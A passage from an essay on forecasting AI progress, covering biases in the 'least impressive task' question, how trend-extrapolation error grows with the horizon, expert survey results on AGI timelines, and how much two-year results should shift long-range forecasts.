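Jessica Taylor's grading ran into this difficulty. In 2023 Taylor discussed a puzzle that asked for 20 words with certain repetitions, and guessed that by 2025 AI might solve it but would probably fail at something similar that was easy for people. Taylor later marked this guess as wrong, citing the progress of reasoning models. That seems harsh given the test Kelly's group reported a year later, which includes written questions about following strict instructions. For each of these questions, at least one recent model had failed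 at least once.

Simple failures can also last because nobody has much reason to fix them. R&D World describes a video in which a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it after a few seconds, and was told the run had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the voice model had no way to start a timer and guessed that a fix might take another year. Timers are easy to program, so the delay reflects OpenAI's priorities and reveals very little about what AI can learn.

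Other failures disappear quickly once a developer cares about fixing them, as those on ARC-AGI-3 did. Successive answers to the least-impressive question therefore mix odd failures that developers have neglected with real limits, and shift unpredictably between them.

To measure progress, askers should instead choose a fixed list of perhaps 100 tasks, from trivial to very hard, and count each year how many AI can do. They should distinguish tasks AI has done once from those it does reliably. They should also add new tasks each year and report these separately, in case developers have trained their models on the old ones. Yearly answers to the least-impressive question are still useful alongside the list, because they show which weaknesses experts have noticed.

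### Which way each bias pushes

Here, progress "looks fast" if the answers make a reader think AI is improving faster than it is, or faster than experts really expected. It "looks slow" if they make a reader think AI is improving more slowly than it is, or than experts really expected.

| Source of bias | How progress looks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | Fast | AI does the named task more often than the expert's general accuracy would suggest |
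| Overconfidence | Either | Forecasts miss on both sides, but the least-impressive question reveals only those that were too low |
| Human difficulty as a guide | Either | Hard school subjects fall early, while chores and simple vision take longer |
| Clear rules | Fast | AI masters the test before the work that the test stands for |
| Persistent simple failures | Slow | One embarrassing weakness can hide improvement everywhere else |

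The target effect belongs with those that make progress look fast, since a laboratory may take up a task because somebody named it.

These biases affect different conclusions, so they don't cancel out. Suppose an expert at the end of 2026 is 95% sure that no AI will be able to count the objects in 1,000 ordinary photographs without a mistake by the end of 2028. The expert chose this as the least impressive task that seemed safe to name, and a developer could easily train a model on it, so a reader should put the chance that AI fails lower than 95%, perhaps nearer 80% if the expert has no track record. If AI still can't do it at the deadline, the reader will have learned something about AI's visual perception and reliability, but almost nothing about how far its best abilities have advanced.

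## Judging what two-year answers say about long-range forecasts

Experts can be well calibrated on the least-impressive question for several years, after allowing for the biases above, and still be unreliable about when AGI will arrive. Errors grow with a forecast's horizon, and over twenty years most of the error comes from a source that hardly matters over two.

### How error grows between two years and twenty

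*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates how far a forecast that simply extends a trend is likely to miss. The paper covers falling costs, such as those of solar panels, but the reasoning applies to anything that tends to change by a steady percentage each year, including the length of software task that AI can complete.

Such growth is easiest to count in doublings. Each year's growth is an average rate plus a random shock. The shocks are independent, with typical size σ and variance σ². Their effects last, because a good year raises the starting point for every later year.

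The forecaster doesn't know the true rate, so estimates it by averaging the growth of the past m years. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's level plus τ times that estimate. It can miss for two reasons:

- New shocks will arrive. The variances of τ independent shocks add up to τσ².
- The estimated rate is slightly wrong. An average of m yearly changes has variance σ²/m. The forecaster multiplies the error in the rate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving τ²σ²/m.

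Past shocks distort the estimate and future shocks do the rest. Since they are independent, the two variances add:

Variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The standard error, the typical size of a miss, is the square root of this. Suppose m is 8, roughly the number of years covered by METR's record of task lengths, which starts in 2019.

| Horizon | From new shocks | From the wrong rate | Total variance | Standard error |
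|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2σ² | 0.5σ² | 2.5σ² | 1.6σ |
| 20 years | 20σ² | 50σ² | 70σ² | 8.4σ |

The standard error grows 5.3 times from the two-year forecast to the twenty-year forecast. The shocks alone would make it grow 3.2 times, the square root of ten. If a typical shock is half a doubling, the two-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.7 and the twenty-year forecast by a factor of 18.

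The main cause of error also changes as forecasts get longer. New shocks account for 80% of the variance at two years, but error in the assumed growth rate accounts for 71% at twenty. A two-year result is therefore a poor test of the growth rate, which matters most in the long run. If the length of tasks AI can complete grows by 1.2 doublings a year and a forecaster assumes one, the forecast will be only 0.4 doublings too low after two years, which is easy to mistake for bad luck. After twenty years it will be four doublings too low, a factor of 16.

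Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making more than 6,000 forecasts from various points in the past. Each forecast used only five years of changes and looked up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years had tended to follow good years, which the simple formula does not account for. With Farmer and Lafond's correction for this, the standard error in the example grows by a factor of 5.9 instead of 5.3.

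They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. That is a reason for extra caution in forecasting AI, because a task length that doubles every seven months is growing faster than any cost on their list fell. Still, their results don't support giving up on long-range forecasts. Some of the 53 trends changed course, but not often or sharply enough to make extending a trend useless.

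### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that whatever produced the past trend will continue to produce it. In AI, a new method can start a new trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) explains METR's task lengths with two S-shaped curves, one for the underlying language models and one for the newer techniques that make them reason. On this account, gains from the underlying models began to slow in late 2024, and progress would soon level off without another breakthrough as large as reasoning. METR fitted an exponential curve, which keeps rising, to much the same data.

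So far the exponential forecast has been more accurate. In November METR reported that AI could do tasks that take a person about a week, with no sign of a plateau. But nine months is too short to show what will happen over twenty years, and someone who believes in the S-curves can attribute the recent progress to another breakthrough.

Skill at following a trend may even make forecasts worse when the trend breaks. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) gave language models 60 numbers from the rising phase of a simulated epidemic, without saying what they were, and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. At the longest range, more capable models made worse forecasts. When the numbers had risen in a straight line before a similar fall, more capable models did better, as usual. People may not make the same mistake, but the experiment is a reason not to choose long-range forecasters by their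 short-range scores alone.

AI may also speed up the research that improves it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extended current trends by three years to forecast a task length of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper warns that AI's contribution to research could make this forecast wrong. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, which suggests that the acceleration may have begun.

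An acceleration that looks modest at first can make a long-range forecast badly wrong. Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles every two years. After two years, AI will have made about 2.9 years' worth of progress at the old pace, so a forecast that assumed a constant pace will be off by less than a year's worth. After twenty years, AI will have made nearly 3,000 years' worth. Something would surely slow the acceleration before then, but a forecaster couldn't tell when from the first two years.

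Governments or companies could also deliberately slow AI down. Past trends contain little evidence about this, so forecasts that extend those trends leave it out. Forecasters now treat it as a real possibility. In a 2026 survey described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

Many surveys tell respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2047 on that assumption, but also sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would rule it out by then, should give it only a 40% chance overall. The least-impressive question has no such condition, so respondents may base their answers on an expected slowdown as well as on AI's weaknesses, and the asker should find out which they are relying on.

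### Errors that experts share

Asking many experts does not remove the errors they share. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.25, a thousand experts are about as informative as four independent ones, by the formula used earlier for Cotra's ten tasks.

Some recent errors do look shared. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one calendar quarter's problems. The problems change, so later scores could be lower, but this one came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

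AI researchers missed by more in a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that they gave AI a 50% chance of being able, within 22 years, to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. About 250 people answered each question of this kind. According to the earlier verdict on Cotra's mathematics forecast, AI did this in about three years.

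Experts can share an error because they learned the same theory. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, recalled that around 2010 researchers thought they understood the theory of machine learning reasonably well, and that it implied today's progress "should have been impossible" with any method in the foreseeable future. Such errors can also last. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts that underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

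Forecasters also rely on the same few measurements. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that the record of AI progress depends heavily on a few sources, and that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale. If METR's task lengths are misleading, everyone who extrapolates from them will be wrong in the same direction.

A long-range forecast needs a unit that will still be meaningful at the end of the period. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is a better unit than a television, for example, because televisions change from decade to decade. Hours of human work may be a poor unit for measuring AI in 2046. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that it is already hard to extend this measure past tasks of about 30 hours, the longest for which human times are available. METR's newer tasks are longer, but most of their human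 times are estimates.

It is also unclear which skills to project into the future. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) points out that many of AI's best skills are in fields where it was nearly useless five years ago, and argues that the natural extrapolation is that AI will become good at things it now does badly. The essay says it would not be surprising if robots were better electricians than the best people by 2029. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would be able to wire a new house within 17 years, or by about 2040. Someone who considers only the tasks AI is likely to master next will miss most of the difference between these two views.

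### Limits that two years do not test

All this makes long-range forecasts less certain, but long timelines can still be reasonable. Some rest on limits that AI has not reached yet. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote that many of his academic colleagues expected language models to stop improving once developers ran out of internet text to train them on. Someone with that view could expect fast progress until the text ran out, and all their two-year forecasts up to that point could be correct.

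The commenter on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* who worked on applications of machine learning had a similar reason for expecting AGI to be distant. In 2017 she expected benchmark scores to keep rising as computers became more powerful, but she was confident that the ideas published by then would not be enough for AGI within five to ten years. Higher scores would not have been evidence against her view, since she had predicted them.

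Someone who expects AI progress to hit a limit doesn't have to give up that view because they can't predict the details of the near future, just as climate forecasts don't depend on predicting each day's weather. But they should be able to say roughly when the limit will start to matter and how outsiders would notice. Suppose they predict that developers will run out of training text by 2028, and models are still improving just as fast in 2030. Then the limit was either in the wrong place or not a limit. If they respond by choosing a later date, they should also become less confident that the limit exists.

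### Why the expected wait can stay the same

People often mock AI researchers for saying AGI is always the same number of years away. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, note that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever someone asks. In their 2012–2013 survey, the median respondent gave even odds of machines that could do most human jobs by 2040, about 27 years ahead. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey collectively put a more demanding standard 24 years away.

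A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay explained why an answer like this can be reasonable. If you roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, you should expect to need twenty rolls. If the first ten rolls fail, you should still expect to need twenty more, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. Your estimate will still be twenty just before the roll that succeeds. You can know in advance that this last estimate will be badly wrong, but you can't avoid the error.

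If AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is always twenty years, so an expert could have said "twenty years" in 2006, 2016 and 2026 without making a mistake in reasoning. But the same expert would have been wrong to be very confident that AGI would not arrive soon, because its chance of arriving is nearly 10% within two years (1 − 0.95²) and 40% within ten. Asked for the least impressive thing AI will not do within two years, this expert could not name even AGI with 95% confidence. That would require a yearly chance of about 2.5% or less, which means an expected wait of at least about forty years.

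Another commenter rightly objected that AI differs from a die because people can study and influence it. Assuming a constant chance is reasonable only if events along the way give no evidence of how close AGI is. If two-year results do give such evidence, surprising progress should shorten the expected wait.

Uncertainty about the die itself has the opposite effect. If you don't know whether it has ten sides or forty, and think each equally likely, you at first expect to need 25 rolls. After twenty failures, you should be 83% sure that it has forty sides and expect to need 35 more. Similarly, each year without AGI is slight evidence that AGI is hard. An expert whose answer stays at "25 years" may have balanced this against evidence of progress, or may not have thought about either. The asker can't tell which from the number alone, and so needs to know what evidence would have changed it.

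### How wording moves the date

The 2016 survey that Yudkowsky cited produced two forecast dates, one for machines doing every task and one for machines doing every occupation. AI Impacts has since asked both questions again.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

To get these dates, Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of years and probabilities and drew a smooth curve through them. They then averaged everyone's curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives the first results, describes the 122 years for every occupation in the same way. People often call these dates medians, which is not quite right. The choice of average can matter a great deal. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for even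 odds was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because some people chose dates centuries away.

The gap between tasks and occupations persisted in a later decade and with a much larger group of respondents, so it isn't due to chance. Question order is one possible cause, because people who received the occupations version had already estimated dates for automating several specific jobs, including that of AI researcher.

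Question order may not explain the whole gap. According to Slate Star Codex, respondents in 2016 put the automation of AI research about 80 years away, almost twice as far as the other group put the automation of every task. Nearly half the gap therefore appeared before anyone reached the last question, though the earlier questions about occupations may already have had some effect. The blog suggested that researchers may have put their own job last because they know in detail how hard it is, while a novelist's work looks simple from outside.

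Grace and colleagues list other possible causes. Only the tasks version told people to assume that nothing would disrupt science. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have estimated when AI would be adopted rather than when it would be able to do the work. Nobody has separated these effects.

Yudkowsky hoped a concrete question would make people less confident that AGI was far away. If thinking about particular jobs caused part of the gap, the concrete questions in these surveys may have done the opposite, leading respondents to forecast AGI decades later.

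The dates also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 34 years away, while the second group's put it 17 years away. But Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found no significant difference between the two formats when they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would have experiences of its own.

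A forecast of this kind has three parts: a task, a date and a probability. Surveys specify the task and either the date or the probability, then ask for the remaining part. The least-impressive question specifies the date and the probability and asks for the task. People can give inconsistent answers depending on which part they are asked to supply, so a cautious two-year answer and a distant date from the same person may not come from one coherent view.

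The 2023 survey is still useful, though AI Impacts' *FAQ* recommends treating its dates as rough estimates. According to the *FAQ*, the group contacted about 20,000 researchers, 15% of whom answered, and tested the questions by having people think aloud while answering them. The group ran the survey again in 2024 but said in October 2025 that the results were still to come.

### What recent panels expect

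The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more frequent survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its members include AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and superforecasters. The experts gave their answers some thought. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and together wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

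The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the AGI forecasts the panel gave in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, AI had to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times what people would cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

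The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

The question is also about what panellists will say, not directly about what AI can do. An earlier LEAP question caused confusion for a similar reason. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of that scenario. But a person could be certain that the scenario will not happen and still expect 23% of a panel to say that it did. The institute corrected its report after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the problem.

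The same survey in 2026 included short-range forecasts, so the two can be compared. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts also gave even odds that the figure would reach eight hours by 2030. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months is about 1.2 doublings, as is growth from 3.4 to eight hours over the next three or four years. Together, the two medians imply that growth would soon fall to a quarter of its pace or less, though medians from separate questions need not be consistent, so perhaps no expert believed exactly this. Researchers can use two-year answers to test that slowdown directly, long before anyone can test the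 2050 date.

So far, news has changed the panel's long-range views only a little. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Nine months later, the average forecast of the experts who answered both times had risen from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters' forecasts rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

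### Wide uncertainty in the wrong place

Since long-range errors are so large, it may seem safest to give a very wide range. Scott Aaronson did this in a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009. He knew of no principle ruling out superhuman AI, but thought it might plausibly take thousands of years. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent", meaning he did not know whether it would take tens, hundreds or thousands of years.

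In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson describes this as a mistake, because he had not taken seriously enough the possibility that AI would begin to transform civilisation within about a decade. He thought he was being as uncertain as possible, but he had demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change and had treated "no dramatic change" as the natural assumption.

The width of someone's range for when AGI will arrive does not show how much probability they put on the next decade. Suppose one person thinks the wait is between 1 and 10,000 years, with equal chances for 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000. Another has the same kind of range, but starts it at ten years. Both ranges span several orders of magnitude and reach 10,000 years, but the first person gives AGI a 25% chance within ten years and the second gives it none.

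Aaronson also partly defends himself. Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI. Like almost everyone else, he didn't foresee how far developers would get by making neural networks larger. Aaronson still knows of no principle that would have let him predict it. He changed his mind when he saw the evidence, around 2020 or 2021, and went to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

A short-range question might have helped Aaronson notice in 2014 that he could not say what stood in the way of much better chatbots. That year it struck him that someone should be able to build one by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why experts weren't trying this and assumed they had a good reason. If someone had asked him then for the least impressive thing a chatbot would not do by 2016, he might have looked for that reason and failed to find one. The forecast itself would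 probably have been correct, since such chatbots took several more years to arrive.

### What a two-year result can change

A two-year result should change an observer's timeline to the extent that rival views gave it different probabilities. Suppose an expert with a long timeline is 95% sure that AI will not do some task within two years, while a colleague who expects AGI soon is only 70% sure. An observer who initially trusts both equally should become 58% confident in the expert's view if AI does not do the task (0.95 ÷ 1.65), and 14% confident if it does (0.05 ÷ 0.35). A failed forecast can therefore weaken a view much more than a correct one supports it. Before making this calculation, the observer should allow for the selection effect, which makes failures more common than the stated 5%.

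If two views led to the same forecast, the result shouldn't favor either one. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* judges that the bullish forecasters who answered the survey about 2025 were about right on benchmark scores overall. That counts against anyone whose longer timeline led them to expect much lower scores, but not against someone who expected the same scores and AGI in 2050, because that person disagrees with the bullish forecasters about what happens after the benchmarks.

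When AI progresses faster or slower than expected, a forecaster can calculate how far to move a long-range date. Suppose a milestone is 20 doublings away and the past eight years averaged one doubling a year, so a forecaster expects it in 20 years. AI then makes two doublings a year for two years. Sixteen doublings remain, and at the new ten-year average of 1.2 a year they should take about 13 more years. The milestone is now expected about 15 years after the original forecast instead of 20. Two of the five years gained come from the extra progress AI has already made, and the rest come from the higher estimate of the rate. A forecaster who thinks a new method or AI's own research caused the surprise could reasonably give the last two years more weight and choose an even earlier date.

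A single task cannot support that calculation, because one success is weak evidence of how fast AI is progressing on other tasks. The forecaster needs a measured trend or a fixed list of tasks. It also helps to decide beforehand which results would change the forecast, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the RAND Corporation drafted mainly by language models. They say people should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines once AI completes software projects of several weeks without help. The week-long tasks that METR reported in November are getting close to that.

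Two good years shift a long-range forecast much more than they narrow it. In the error formula, two more years of data raise m from 8 to 10, which reduces the standard error at twenty years by about 7%, from 8.4σ to 7.7σ. An expert whose 80% credible interval for AGI ran from 2030 to 2070 may have good reason to shift it after seeing what AI can do by the end of 2028, but should leave it nearly as wide.
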